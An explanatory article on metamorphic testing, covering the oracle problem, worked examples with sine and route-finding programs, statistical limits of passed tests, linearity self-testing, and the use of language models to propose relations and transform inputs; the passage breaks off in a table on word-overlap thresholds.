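# Metamorphic testing of machine learning systems

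## Testing software without known correct answers

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when the correct output is unknown. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related in the way correct outputs must be. Chen, Cheung and Yiu named the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). Testers have since used it on compilers, search engines, bioinformatics programs, and machine learning systems ranging from simple classifiers to driving systems and language models.

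The sine function is the standard example. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could tell by looking whether that is correct. But sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so the program must return the same value for π − 12 as for 12, within rounding error. If the values differ by more than that, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the correct value of sin(12).

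### The oracle problem

Testing a program requires a way to decide whether its output on a given input is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work. A formal specification or an earlier version of the same program can serve as an oracle. Very often the oracle is a person who judges the output, which is slow and expensive.

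The oracle problem is the situation in which no oracle exists or using one takes too many resources. Elaine Weyuker described it early on, in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. The problem is common, since people often write a program because they don't know the answer. Chen, Cheung and Yiu cite Weyuker for the view that in most situations an oracle is not available in practice.

Route-finding shows how quickly a program's output can become hard to check. Suppose a program finds the shortest route between two points in a graph, which is a set of points joined by edges that each have a length. Looking up the route's edges is enough to confirm that it exists. Checking by brute force that no shorter route exists requires going through all the other routes, and Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) note in *Metamorphic Testing* that their number grows exponentially with the number of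 points.

A missing oracle also makes other testing work less useful. Researchers have spent decades developing ways to generate test inputs automatically, but an input that makes a program fail is of no use if nobody recognises the failure. A tester who feeds random inputs to a program without an oracle will notice crashes but few other failures.

### How a metamorphic test works

In an undirected graph, where every edge runs both ways, the shortest route from start to goal is as long as the shortest route back. So the tester can swap the start and goal, run the program again, and check that the two lengths match.

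In 1998, Chen and colleagues published a faulty route-finder that this test exposes. The usual algorithm keeps the shortest distance found so far for every point and replaces it only when it finds a shorter one. The faulty version omits the comparison and always overwrites the old distance with the new one. Suppose a triangle has an edge of length 3 between s and t, one of length 1 between s and m, and one of length 5 between m and t. The shortest route from s to t is the direct one. The faulty program records its length as 3, moves on to m because m is nearest, computes 1 + 5 = 6 for the detour, and overwrites the 3 with 6. From t to s, it records 3 for s and 5 for m, then stops at s because s is nearest, and returns 3. The outputs, 6 and 3, should match, so the program is faulty, although a tester who saw only these two numbers would not know which, if either, was right.

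The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues states the general form. Let f be the function that the program is supposed to compute. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ and their outputs f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), where "necessary" means that the property follows logically from what f is. Most relations in use are implications:

if r(x₁, …, xₙ) holds between the inputs, then s(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds between the outputs, with n ≥ 2.

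For the sine example, n is 2, r is the condition x₂ = π − x₁, and s is the equation f(x₁) = f(x₂). To test a program P, the tester replaces f with P and checks whether the relation still holds. The tester doesn't need to know whether P(x) = f(x) for any single x, which would require an oracle.

In practice the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a relation that correct outputs must satisfy.
2. Take a source input, either from an existing set of tests or at random.
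3. Apply the relation's transformation to it, which gives the follow-up input (some relations call for several).
4. Run the program on all of them.
5. Compare the outputs. If they break the relation, the result is a violation, and the program is faulty.

A source input and its follow-up inputs form a metamorphic group, which the tester judges as one test. Finding a metamorphic relation usually takes a person who knows what the program is for, but after that, a script can do nearly everything else.

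A relation can also be an inequality. Adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues tested this on Google, where "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. The relation held, and they could check it even though nobody knows how many results either search should have returned.

The tester cannot always write the follow-up input in advance, because it may depend on the first output. Suppose the route-finder returns a route from a to b that passes through c. Then the shortest distance from a to c plus the shortest distance from c to b must equal the length of the whole route. Unlike swapping start and goal, this relation also works on one-way streets. It also catches the fault on the triangle above, where the program returns a route of length 6 from s to t through m, but returns 1 for s to m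 and 4 for m to t, which add up to 5.

A property of a single output, such as a sine lying between −1 and 1, is useful to check but is not a metamorphic relation, because it does not connect different inputs. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs written for the same job and looks for disagreement, while metamorphic testing gives several inputs to one program. Testing against labels uses the label as the oracle, comparing each output with an answer recorded beforehand for that input.

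### Where the method came from

Chen, Cheung and Yiu were addressing more than the oracle problem in 1998. They first complained that testers value tests that expose faults but pay little further attention to tests that pass, wasting the information these still carry about the program. They proposed building new tests from the passed ones, always assuming that the program was faulty even though its output appeared correct. They called the approach metamorphic because the new tests evolve from the old ones.

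One example from Chen and colleagues is a binary search, which looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Their program has a bug that makes it skip one element too many when it moves to the upper half. When it searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it still correctly returns position 6. They then search for 18 and 40, the neighbours of 25 in the list, and the program finds neither.

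The tester knows the right positions here, so this example is about choosing good tests and has little to do with missing oracles. Another example is closer to how people now use the method. A program correctly solves three linear equations in three unknowns. The tester then swaps the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, but the program reports that no solution exists. The program has a bug in how it picks the coefficient to eliminate with at each step, and the original order of the equations happened to hide it. Substituting the first answer into the equations would not have revealed the bug, because that answer was correct.

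In the original 1998 paper, Chen and colleagues wrote that metamorphic testing works without an oracle, and in their conclusion they called this use particularly interesting. They also wanted it to run on software in everyday use, whose outputs nobody verifies, so they required that building and checking a new test take less time than running the program. Their 2018 review slightly understates the original paper's attention to the oracle problem, since it describes the method as beginning as a way of generating tests, with its value against the oracle problem becoming apparent soon after.

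Before metamorphic testing, Ammann and Knight (1986) proposed running one program on several versions of an input in *Data Diversity*. Their aim was to keep faulty programs working in avionics and life-support systems. They had noticed that software often fails only in special cases, so a program that fails on one input may well succeed on an equivalent input expressed a little differently. For example, a program can compute sin x directly, or split x into a + b and calculate the result from the sines of a, π/2 − b, π/2 − a and b. Ammann and Knight described two ways to use such "re-expressed" inputs. A system can run several copies of the program on different versions of the input and take a vote, or it can run the program once and retry with a re-expressed input if the output fails a check.

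*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report to NASA, describes a pilot study of retrying. The programs took radar tracks as input, and for each retry the researchers shifted every point in a track a tiny distance in a random direction. Of seven known faults, four stopped causing failures after a single retry, even with the smallest shift. Another was still 75 per cent as likely to cause a failure as before, even after three retries with the largest shift. The results varied because the faults had different-sized failure regions, Ammann and Knight's term for the sets of inputs on which a given fault produces a wrong output. Some regions were so small that the slightest shift moved the input outside them, while others were large enough to contain most of the shifted inputs. Metamorphic testing has the same difficulty, because it can't reveal a fault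 when the follow-up input goes wrong in the same way as the source input.

Those figures assume an oracle that checks each output perfectly. Four years later, the same group tested software without one in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection* (Knight, Ammann and Santos, 1991). They planted faults in several pieces of commercial software, ran the software on re-expressed inputs and looked for unexpected differences between the outputs. They concluded that this can be an effective way to detect errors. Their procedure seems to differ from metamorphic testing only in its name and its narrower range of relations, since the outputs had to be the same or "simply related". Segura and colleagues credit the 1998 work with generalising from such identities to relations of any type, including inequalities and subsets. The search-engine test shows that this was useful, but it was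 a smaller step than the new name suggests.

### Why machine learning has an oracle problem

People train a model on examples because they cannot write down the rule they want it to follow. Nobody can spell out what a cat looks like in pixels, so nobody can write a cat-recognition program by hand or a specification for checking the trained model. The examples have to serve as the specification. Seca (2021) writes in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* that in machine learning the data is the oracle, and that the data may misrepresent the problem.

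Companies often pay outside firms to label data by hand, which is expensive, and the labels can be wrong or arbitrary. Seca gives the example of a photograph of a bucket full of oranges. If the label is "bucket", a model that answers "oranges" is marked wrong, even though the answer is reasonable. A model in use also receives inputs that nobody has labelled.

When a machine learning model gives a wrong answer, the code may contain a bug, such as mixing up two columns of a table or leaving a term out of a formula. But the model may also have learned the wrong function even though the code is correct, a complication that ordinary software mostly lacks. Seca's review mentions voter surveys that reach only people with landlines. Correct code that trains a model on such a survey will produce a model of landline owners, and reading the code will not reveal the problem.

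A bug that lowers accuracy on labelled examples by a few points looks the same as a slightly harder problem. The standard practice is cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and testing on the rest, then rotating the parts. Seca cites Xie and colleagues' finding that cross-validation does not detect faults in classification programs well enough by itself.

Metamorphic relations can help to distinguish a bug in the code from a model's failure at its task, provided the tester is clear about whether f stands for the learning algorithm or the task. In the first case, f is the algorithm as a textbook defines it. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, labels a new case by finding the closest training cases. Adding an attribute with the same constant value to every case, old and new, changes none of the distances, so the prediction must not change either. If it does, the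 code has a bug. In the second case, f is the task that people want done. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat when tilted slightly, so the answer ought to stay the same. But the algorithm's definition does not guarantee this, and a model may break the relation even when the code works as intended.

Seca, following Xie and colleagues, calls the first kind of relation a necessary property of the algorithm and the second an expected property. Necessary properties are used to verify that the code implements the algorithm, and expected properties to find out whether the result is what users need. The repairs also differ, because a programmer can correct a bug in the code, but a learned error calls for different data, different training or another kind of model. Expected properties stretch the original definition, since they come from human judgement about the task, which can be wrong. Anyone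 testing a large trained model on its answers has to rely almost entirely on these weaker relations.

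## What a passed or failed relation proves

If a relation follows with certainty from the definition of f, a violation proves that at least one answer in the metamorphic group is wrong. Even then, a violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a pass proves nothing about any single answer.

### Violations

A violation proves that an answer is wrong only if the relation is exact and the tester applied it properly. Even then, it doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the triangle example, the test gave no reason to suspect the 6 rather than the 3.

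A violated relation is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the program is faulty. A programmer who has to repair it needs more information because, as Chen and colleagues point out in their 2018 review, many debugging methods start from a run that failed. One method searches only the statements that the failing run executed. A violation doesn't show which run failed, so the programmer has to search the statements that any run in the group executed. These include the faulty statement, but there is more code to read.

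The uncertainty matters more when a system has to return an answer anyway. Chen and colleagues describe a scheme that runs the program on the original input, t₁, and on three variants, t₂, t₃ and t₄, linked by relations that require equal outputs. The system compares the outputs for t₁ and t₂, t₂ and t₃, and t₁ and t₄. If only t₂ and t₃ disagree, t₁ is not involved in any violation, so the system returns the output for t₁. But the comparisons would give the same results if the program had made the same mistake on t₁, t₂ and t₄ and got only t₃ right, and the system would then return a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme can accept wrong outputs and discard right ones.

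### Passes and consistent errors

A program can get almost every answer wrong and still pass. The sine function satisfies these three relations for every x:

- sin(π − x) = sin x
- sin(−x) = −sin x
- sin²x + sin²(x + π/2) = 1

Suppose a programmer mistakenly multiplies the angle by 3, so the program returns sin 3x. For π − x it returns sin(3π − 3x), which equals sin 3x because 3π is π plus a full turn. For −x it returns −sin 3x. For x + π/2 it returns sin(3x + 3π/2), which is −cos 3x, so the squares of the outputs for x and x + π/2 add up to 1. The program therefore satisfies all three relations on every input, but its answer is wrong unless x is a multiple of π or an odd multiple of π/4.

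One known value exposes the fault. The sine of π/2 is 1, but the program returns sin(3π/2), which is −1. An input whose correct output the tester knows independently is called an anchor.

Smaller errors can be easier to catch. A program that returns sin x + 0.1 is always off by 0.1, and it breaks two of the three relations on nearly every input. A program that returns 2 sin x breaks only the relation between squares, which add up to 4 instead of 1.

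| Program returns | sin(π − x) = sin x | sin(−x) = −sin x | sin²x + sin²(x + π/2) = 1 | Output for π/2 (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x + 0.1 | holds | broken | broken | 1.1 |
| 2 sin x | holds | holds | broken | 2 |
| sin 3x | holds | holds | holds | −1 |
| sin 5x | holds | holds | holds | 1 |

The sin 3x program makes consistent errors, meaning that each wrong answer comes with related answers that are wrong in a matching way. Researchers have measured how often language models do this, but it follows from logic alone that such errors can pass a metamorphic test, because the test compares the program's outputs with each other and never with f. Every function that satisfies the relation will pass, and f is only one of them. A program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies the first two sine relations. A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" satisfies every invariance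 relation, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a way that should not matter.

The three sine relations connect each angle x to only seven others on the circle: −x, and both x and −x shifted by 90°, 180° or 270°. A program could therefore use arbitrary numbers between −1 and 1 for all the angles strictly between 0° and 45°, calculate the values for the rest of the circle from them, and still satisfy all three relations.

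Adding a relation helps only if it rules out incorrect programs that the existing relations allow. Chen and colleagues also list sin(x + 2π) = sin x, but this follows from the first two relations in the table, so any function that satisfies those two also satisfies it. A more useful relation is that the sines of three angles spaced 120° apart add up to zero. The sin 3x program violates this on nearly every input because it returns the same number for all three angles. But a program that returns sin 5x satisfies this relation too.

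Chen and colleagues conclude that metamorphic testing can alleviate the oracle problem but never completely solve it. A program usually has a huge number of necessary properties, and they consider it almost impossible to collect them all. They add that even a complete collection might not amount to an oracle. This seems too pessimistic, because their definition is broad enough to count "each output equals the correct answer" as a relation. A complete collection would therefore contain an oracle, though nobody could check that relation without already having one.

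### How many tests are enough

A fault may produce violations on only some inputs. Let λ be the violation rate, the share of metamorphic groups that produce a violation. If the tester draws n groups independently at random, all of them pass with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

When λ = 0.01, a tester who runs 300 groups has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. When λ = 0.001, the chance drops to 26 per cent, and the tester needs about 3,000 groups to bring it back to 95 per cent.

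The formula also gives an upper bound on λ after a run of passes. If n random groups all pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that λ is below roughly 3/n, because a violation rate of 3/n would produce n passes only about 5 per cent of the time. The bound is 1 per cent after 300 passes and 0.1 per cent after 3,000.

The 3/n bound holds only for independent draws, and only for the kind of input the tester draws. Altering ten photographs in 30 ways each produces 300 groups, but they are not all independent of one another. Chen and colleagues cite a count by Segura and colleagues in which 57 per cent of source inputs in earlier studies were random and 34 per cent came from existing test suites. Passes on an existing suite are still useful, but the bound doesn't automatically apply to them.

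If λ is zero, the formula gives a detection probability of zero for every n. A tester could run the three relations on the sin 3x program a billion times and learn nothing about its fault. The passes would correctly show that λ is tiny, but λ is not the error rate.

The violation rate λ sets a lower limit on the error rate, but no matching upper limit. Every violation requires at least one wrong output, so for a relation between two inputs, the error rates on source inputs and follow-up inputs add up to at least λ. If 10 per cent of pairs produce violations, the program is wrong on at least 5 per cent of inputs, averaged over the two sets.

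### What anchors add

An anchor supplies information that the relations lack, and the relations can extend it to other inputs. Chen and colleagues give the example of a function for which f(kx) = k f(x) whenever k is a nonzero whole number. Suppose someone has proved that the program satisfies this relation on every input, and a test shows that its output for 2 is correct. Then its outputs for 4, 6, 8 and so on must also be correct, without further tests. If 1 is a valid input, the output for 2 must be twice the output for 1, so the outputs for 1 and all other whole numbers are correct too.

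The proof is essential here because testing the relation on a sample of inputs, even with no violations, doesn't establish it for the others. Chen and colleagues describe a method called semi-proving, which analyses the program using symbols instead of particular numbers. If the proof fails, the method gives the condition under which the relation breaks, for example that one input is twice the other plus 5. A programmer learns more from that condition than from a single failing pair such as 11 and 3. But proofs can be hard, and the verifier may have to settle for a weaker relation such as f(−x) = −f(x), which extends each correct answer to only one other input.

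An anchor checks only the outputs that the relations connect to it. From sin(π/2) = 1, the three sine relations give the sines of 0, π and the other multiples of π/2, but not the sine of 1. The choice of anchor also matters. The sin 3x program returns the right answer at 0 and at π/4. The sin 5x program satisfies all the relations above and correctly returns 1 for π/2, but an anchor at π/4 exposes the error, because the program returns about −0.71 instead of 0.71.

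### The linearity test

For some functions, passing a relation on random inputs provably limits the error rate. The best-known case is the linearity test, which Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced in *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (1990), eight years before metamorphic testing got its name.

Here, a function is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. The inputs and outputs must come from finite groups, which are finite sets with an addition that can be undone. An example is the whole numbers from 0 to R − 1, where sums wrap round to 0 when they reach R. The tester picks x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. This is a metamorphic test with two source inputs and one follow-up input.

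Let δ be the share of inputs on which the program differs from the nearest linear function. According to Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, the analysis by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld showed that

λ ≥ 2δ/9, or equivalently δ ≤ 4.5λ.

A program with a low violation rate must therefore be close to a linear function. If 300 random groups pass, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that λ is below about 1 per cent, and therefore that the program agrees with some linear function on at least 95.5 per cent of inputs. Bellare and colleagues proved a stronger bound, δ ≤ λ, for programs that take a string of bits and return one bit. For those programs, 300 passes give the same confidence that the program agrees with a linear function on at least 99 per cent of inputs.

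Wrong answers can still cancel out in this test. When outputs are single bits, a wrong answer is a flipped bit, and flipping two of the three bits in the equation leaves it true. But this doesn't happen often enough to hide a large error. Bellare and colleagues' formula gives a violation rate of just under 3 per cent for a program that differs from a linear function on 1 per cent of inputs. Roughgarden's *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) describes the theorem as showing that a global violation of linearity implies many local ones.

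The proof defines a function g by vote. For a given input x, each possible r gives one vote, f(x + r) − f(r), where f is the function the program computes, and g(x) is the most common result. If the program were perfectly linear, every vote would equal f(x). In Bellare and colleagues' summary, if the violation rate is small enough, an overwhelming majority of the votes agree, g is linear, and g is close to f.

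The vote is trustworthy because r is chosen at random. If r is uniformly random, so is x + r for any x, so each vote depends on the program's answers for two random inputs and not on its answer for x. But in the sine test, x determines π − x, so every test of x with that relation uses the same second input, and the program can be wrong on both.

The vote can also correct the program's answers. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the example of a program that computes x mod R, the remainder when x is divided by R. Suppose the program is wrong on a fifth of inputs. Each vote uses two answers, so it is wrong at most two-fifths of the time. The user can repeat the vote with fresh random numbers and take the most common result. With enough repeats, this gives the right answer with as much confidence as desired, even for an input on which the program always fails.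 The fault-tolerance scheme with four related inputs had no such guarantee, because nothing limited how often its answers were wrong together.

### Finding the right linear function

Passing the linearity test shows that the program is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. A program that returns 2x mod R instead of x mod R satisfies f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) on every input, but is wrong whenever x is not a multiple of R. This program is the counterpart of the sin 3x program.

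Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second check, which Warmbrand calls the neighbour test. The tester picks a random z and checks that the program's output for z + 1 is one more than its output for z, wrapping round at R. The program that returns 2x mod R fails because its output goes up by 2.

This checks the anchor f(1) = 1 more robustly. Checking the program's output for 1 directly would be risky, since a program close to the wrong linear function might happen to be right on that one input. Subtracting the output for z from the output for z + 1 recovers the linear function's value at 1 from outputs at random inputs, as the vote does.

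In *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014) build the known value into the relation they use to test programs that multiply n-bit numbers by a fixed number b. The tester calculates b × 2ⁿ by shifting the binary digits of b by n places, then checks whether the outputs for x and 2ⁿ − x add up to it. A second check splits random inputs into random pairs. If a program is wrong on at least an eighth of inputs, 96 repetitions of the first check and about 709 of the second expose the fault with probability at least 3/4, however large n is. If the tester doesn't know b, a variant can show that the program multiplies by some number on most inputs, but not that it is the number the user wanted.

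### What most relations lack

Metamorphic testing usually has no theorem that bounds the error rate of a system that passes. Chen and colleagues say the field lacks comprehensive work on its fundamental theory. Rubinfeld's lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* say that certain classes of functions can be self-tested and self-corrected. Warmbrand's examples are all mathematical, including modular, matrix and polynomial multiplication.

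These functions share a property called random self-reducibility, which means that f(x) is easy to calculate from the values of f at randomly distributed inputs. Photographs have no comparable property. A slightly tilted photograph of a cat is nearly identical to the original, so a model that mistakes the original for a dog may well make the same mistake on the tilted copy. Combining the cat photograph with a random second photograph would add a new input, but no known equation links the correct label of the combination to the labels of its parts.

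For any two angles, sin(x + y) sin(x − y) = sin²x − sin²y, so a tester can pair x with a random y and reach every part of the circle. This relation constrains a program far more than a fixed reflection does. But a program that computes sin 3x or 2 sin x would also satisfy it, so the tester would still need anchors.

Without a theorem, testers can try to measure how thorough their tests are. In *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024) assume that nobody can collect all the necessary properties of a program, so they propose pairing each source input with at least k relations that require different kinds of connection between the outputs. In experiments on seven programs, test suites that scored higher on their measure usually found more faults. But a high score doesn't limit the error rate. The three sine relations require equal outputs, opposite outputs, and outputs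 whose squares add up to 1, respectively, so they meet the requirement for k = 3, yet the sin 3x program passes them all.

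## Choosing relations, transforming inputs and comparing outputs

Any trigonometry textbook lists relations for the sine function, but for most programs the tester has to find the relations, then decide how to alter the inputs and when two outputs count as matching. A mistake in any of these steps can make the test miss a fault or produce a false positive, meaning a reported violation that no fault caused.

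### Kinds of relation

An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the label.

Some relations instead require the output to change when the tester changes something that matters. Zheng and colleagues describe a test in which researchers altered what a piece of code does, then checked whether a language model updated its summary of the code. Relations of this kind catch programs that ignore their input. The classifier that labels every photograph "cat", for example, fails when the tester replaces the cat with a dog and requires a new label.

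Monotonicity relations specify the direction in which an output may change. For example, if every number in a list goes up by the same positive amount, the average must not go down. *Exploring a Test Data-Driven Method for Selecting and Constraining Metamorphic Relations* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) uses this relation together with five similar ones, such as shuffling the list or removing an element. Monotonicity is easy to check but weak, because a program that returns twice the average or always returns 7 would also pass.

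Additive relations specify how outputs combine. *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the relation A × B + A × C = A × (B + C) for a program that multiplies matrices, which needs two source inputs and one follow-up input. Set relations do the same for outputs that are collections. If a web search returns some results from Australian sites, those results should still appear when the tester restricts the search to Australian sites.

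In a logical relation, the answers to several questions constrain one another. *METAMON* (2025) describes a testing tool that asks a language model whether a program behaves as its documentation says. If the tester inverts the question, a consistent model gives the opposite answer. For forecasts, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and researchers can measure a deviation by the profit it would guarantee to someone betting against the model. Logical relations can miss errors too, because a model that misreads the documentation can still answer both versions of the question consistently.

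### Finding relations

At first, testers thought up relations case by case. Li and colleagues found no paper on a systematic method before 2008, ten years after the invention of metamorphic testing. They counted 75 such papers published by the end of 2023, 57 of them since 2019.

A mathematical theory of the task is the safest source of relations. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) argues that testers usually guess, mine or crowd-source their relations, so nobody can be sure they are valid. But for programs that search for the best plan under given limits, optimisation theory provides many proven relations. For example, giving a factory more machine hours can never lower its best achievable profit.

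Where no such theory exists, a domain expert may know how the output should respond to a change. Li and colleagues describe guidelines under which a simulation's tester asks how changing a parameter would affect the results. A relation based on knowledge of the real system tests whether the model suits its purpose, while one based on the details of the code tests whether the programmers implemented the model correctly. This distinction is the same as the one between expected and necessary properties.

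METRIC is a systematic method for deriving relations from a specification. The tester lists the properties of the input that matter and divides each into ranges that do not overlap. Suppose an airline's baggage fee depends on cabin class (economy or business) and weight (within the allowance or over it). These combine into four types of input, called frames. The tester then compares two frames at a time and checks whether their outputs always have a definite relationship. An overweight economy bag must cost more than an economy bag within the allowance, so that pair yields a relation. A later version, METRIC+, also divides up the outputs, for example into zero and positive fees, which helps the tester identify possible relationships.

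The method can produce far more relations than anyone would think of unaided. Fu and colleagues applied METRIC+ to a baggage-fee program of 101 lines and got 735 relations from 40 frames. For *grep*, a tool that searches text for patterns, they got 25,168 relations. But a person still has to judge the pairs, which Fu and colleagues call labour-intensive, especially for complex programs.

Some relations are already in developers' tests. A developer may encrypt a message, decrypt it and check that the original comes back, without calling this metamorphic testing. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that mined test suites for such cases and found them in only 20 per cent of projects and about 1 per cent of all the test cases studied. Many also work only for the pair of inputs that the developer typed in. Zheng and colleagues describe MR-Adopt, a tool that has a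 language model write a general transformation from one such pair. It succeeded for over 72 per cent of these incomplete relations. Other tools look for relations by searching code comments for phrases like "same as".

A tester can also start from a standard list of relations and use the program's behaviour to choose among them. Duque-Torres and colleagues ran 25 functions on random lists of whole numbers to see which of their six relations each function satisfied. They treated a relation as inapplicable to a function if it failed on every input, and kept it if it never failed. Relations that failed on some inputs but not others needed a closer look, because many hold on only part of the input range. For example, doubling every number in a list raises the sum of (1, 2) from 3 to 6 but lowers the sum of (−1, −2) from −3 to −6, so the relation "the sum does not go down" holds only if the tester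 limits it to lists whose sum is not negative.

Selecting relations by a program's behaviour is circular when the aim is to find faults in that program. If a fault breaks a valid relation on every input, the tester will discard the relation and miss the fault. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about tools that search a program's inputs and outputs for equations, since the program may be wrong. This way of selecting relations makes more sense for checking whether a later version of a trusted program behaves differently.

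### Language models as a source of relations

Since 2023, researchers have also asked language models to propose relations. In the largest study, *Can Large Language Models Discover Metamorphic Relations?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this for 37 systems from earlier research on metamorphic testing. Of the relations that GPT-3.5 proposed, 29.86 per cent were valid, compared with 43.79 per cent for GPT-4. Most of the valid relations had not been identified in any previous study. For GPT-4, these new valid relations made up 38.63 per cent of all proposals, or nearly nine in ten of the valid ones.

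Zhang and colleagues used November 2023 versions of the two models, so current models probably do better. Still, more than half of the relations GPT-4 proposed were wrong, so a tester would have had to check them before using them. A relation was "new" only in the sense that earlier papers did not include it, and it may or may not find faults that the known relations miss.

Xu and colleagues tested four more recent models on 100 methods (named pieces of code that each do one job) from open-source Java projects. With plain prompting, between 41 and 55 per cent of the generated tests were valid. Their tool, MR-Coupler, raised this to between 72 and 85 per cent. It first looks for methods that belong together, like `encrypt` and `decrypt`, by comparing their names, the functions they call and the data they share. On average this leaves about 7 of 30 candidates to pair with the method under test.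 The language model then only has to work out how the two methods in a pair are related, which is easier than inventing a relation.

| Model | Valid tests, plain prompting | Valid tests, MR-Coupler | False alarms, plain prompting | False alarms, MR-Coupler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.7% | 71.8% | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-coder-Flash | 47.5% | 81.0% | 20.7% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.6% | 84.9% | 12.7% | 8.7% |
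| DeepSeek-V3.1-Think | 55.4% | 83.6% | 10.8% | 5.5% |

In the table, the valid share is a percentage of all generated tests, including those that did not run or were not proper metamorphic tests, while the false-alarm share is a percentage of usable tests only. With plain prompting, about half of GPT-4o mini's tests were unusable, so most of its failures came from bad code rather than false relations. Zhang and colleagues' figures measure whether the relations themselves are true, so the two studies are hard to compare directly.

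Xu and colleagues also define "valid" more leniently, counting a test as valid if it runs and passes on the latest version of the project, which they assume is unlikely to contain a bug. A test of a relation that is false in general can pass if the chosen inputs happen to satisfy the relation.

To remove false relations, MR-Coupler runs each test on about ten further inputs, both on the original program and on mutants, which are copies with a planted fault. A correct relation should pass more often on the original, so the filter keeps a test only if it does so or if it passes every time on both the original and the mutant. Under one false relation that the language model generated, encrypting a text with the default alphabet should give the same result as encrypting it with an alphabet of the user's choice. That test passed on 20 per cent of inputs with the original program but on all of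 them with a mutant that ignored the user's alphabet, so the tool discarded it. The filter would also discard a correct relation that a real bug breaks on every input. Even so, MR-Coupler's tests detected 22 of 50 real bugs.

Other researchers give the model more guidance. Zheng and colleagues have the model check its proposals against knowledge of the field, then revise them after feedback from experts. For a nuclear-engineering program, their method found all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 more. Some evaluations don't establish whether the relations are true. *Repository-Aware Metamorphic Relation Generation for Augmented Reality Applications using Large Language Models* (2026) scores proposals for their structure, their diversity and how much of the code they cover, but a well-formed, testable relation can still be false.

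### Making the follow-up inputs

The simplest transformations follow a fixed rule. A script can shuffle a list, add a typing error, replace a word with a synonym, or rotate, blur or darken a photograph. Rules need little computation and do the same thing every time, but they cannot rewrite a sentence in another style.

Testers now use language models to paraphrase inputs and change their dialect. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) presents LLMORPH, a tool that combines both approaches and uses 36 relations from a catalogue of 191. For images, Zheng and colleagues describe DILLEMA. One model writes a caption for the photograph, and a language model picks out details it can change without affecting the right answer, such as the colour of a car. An image generator then draws a new picture from the altered caption and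 the layout of the original. In testing driving systems, a separate difficulty is whether altered road scenes look real enough.

All of these methods can change the meaning that the tester wanted to preserve. A handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Replacing "good" with "excellent" is harmless if the program only decides whether a review is positive, but it may well be wrong if the program predicts a star rating. So a transformation that is safe for one task may not be safe for another. The problem arises even with program code, where meaning is exact. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of tools that detect defects in code, which found that many publicly shared transformations meant to preserve a program's behaviour had changed it.

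Even a few bad transformations can produce most of the reported violations. Suppose a language model violates a relation on 2 per cent of correctly transformed inputs. Suppose also that the transformation changes the meaning of 5 per cent of inputs, and that the model rightly gives a different answer each time. Among 1,000 metamorphic groups, 50 will produce false positives and the other 950 will produce about 19 real violations, so nearly three quarters of the reported violations will be false.

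The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the altered question has a different correct answer but the model repeats its old one, at least one of the answers is wrong, and the group still passes. Reading the reported violations will never reveal this, so the tester has to check a random sample of all the transformed inputs, including those that passed. When the inputs are code, the tester can run the original and altered versions on the same data and see if they behave alike.

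### Comparing the outputs

Exact equality works for labels, counts and other outputs that can take only a limited set of values. It is strict but can still miss a change. For example, if a classifier's confidence in "cat" falls from 99 to 51 per cent, the test still passes because the label is the same.

Computers round numbers, so comparing numerical outputs requires a tolerance. For sine, a tester might accept any difference below a billionth, which is far larger than the usual rounding error and far smaller than the error most faults cause. Choosing a tolerance is harder if the program adds up millions of rounded numbers, because the accumulated rounding error may be as large as the error from a small fault.

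Text is harder still, because two answers can mean the same thing without sharing many words. Testers often calculate a similarity score and report a violation if it is below a threshold. Word overlap is one of the simplest scores. It divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about a medicine with "Take two tablets a day with food". The tester rephrases the question six times and gets these answers:

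| Answer to the follow-up question | Same advice? | Overlap | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With food, take two tablets a day | yes | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| Take two tablets each day with food | yes | 0.75 | pass | false positive |
| Take ten tablets a day with food | no | 0.75 | missed fault | violation |
| Two a day at mealtimes | yes | 0.33 | pass | false positive |
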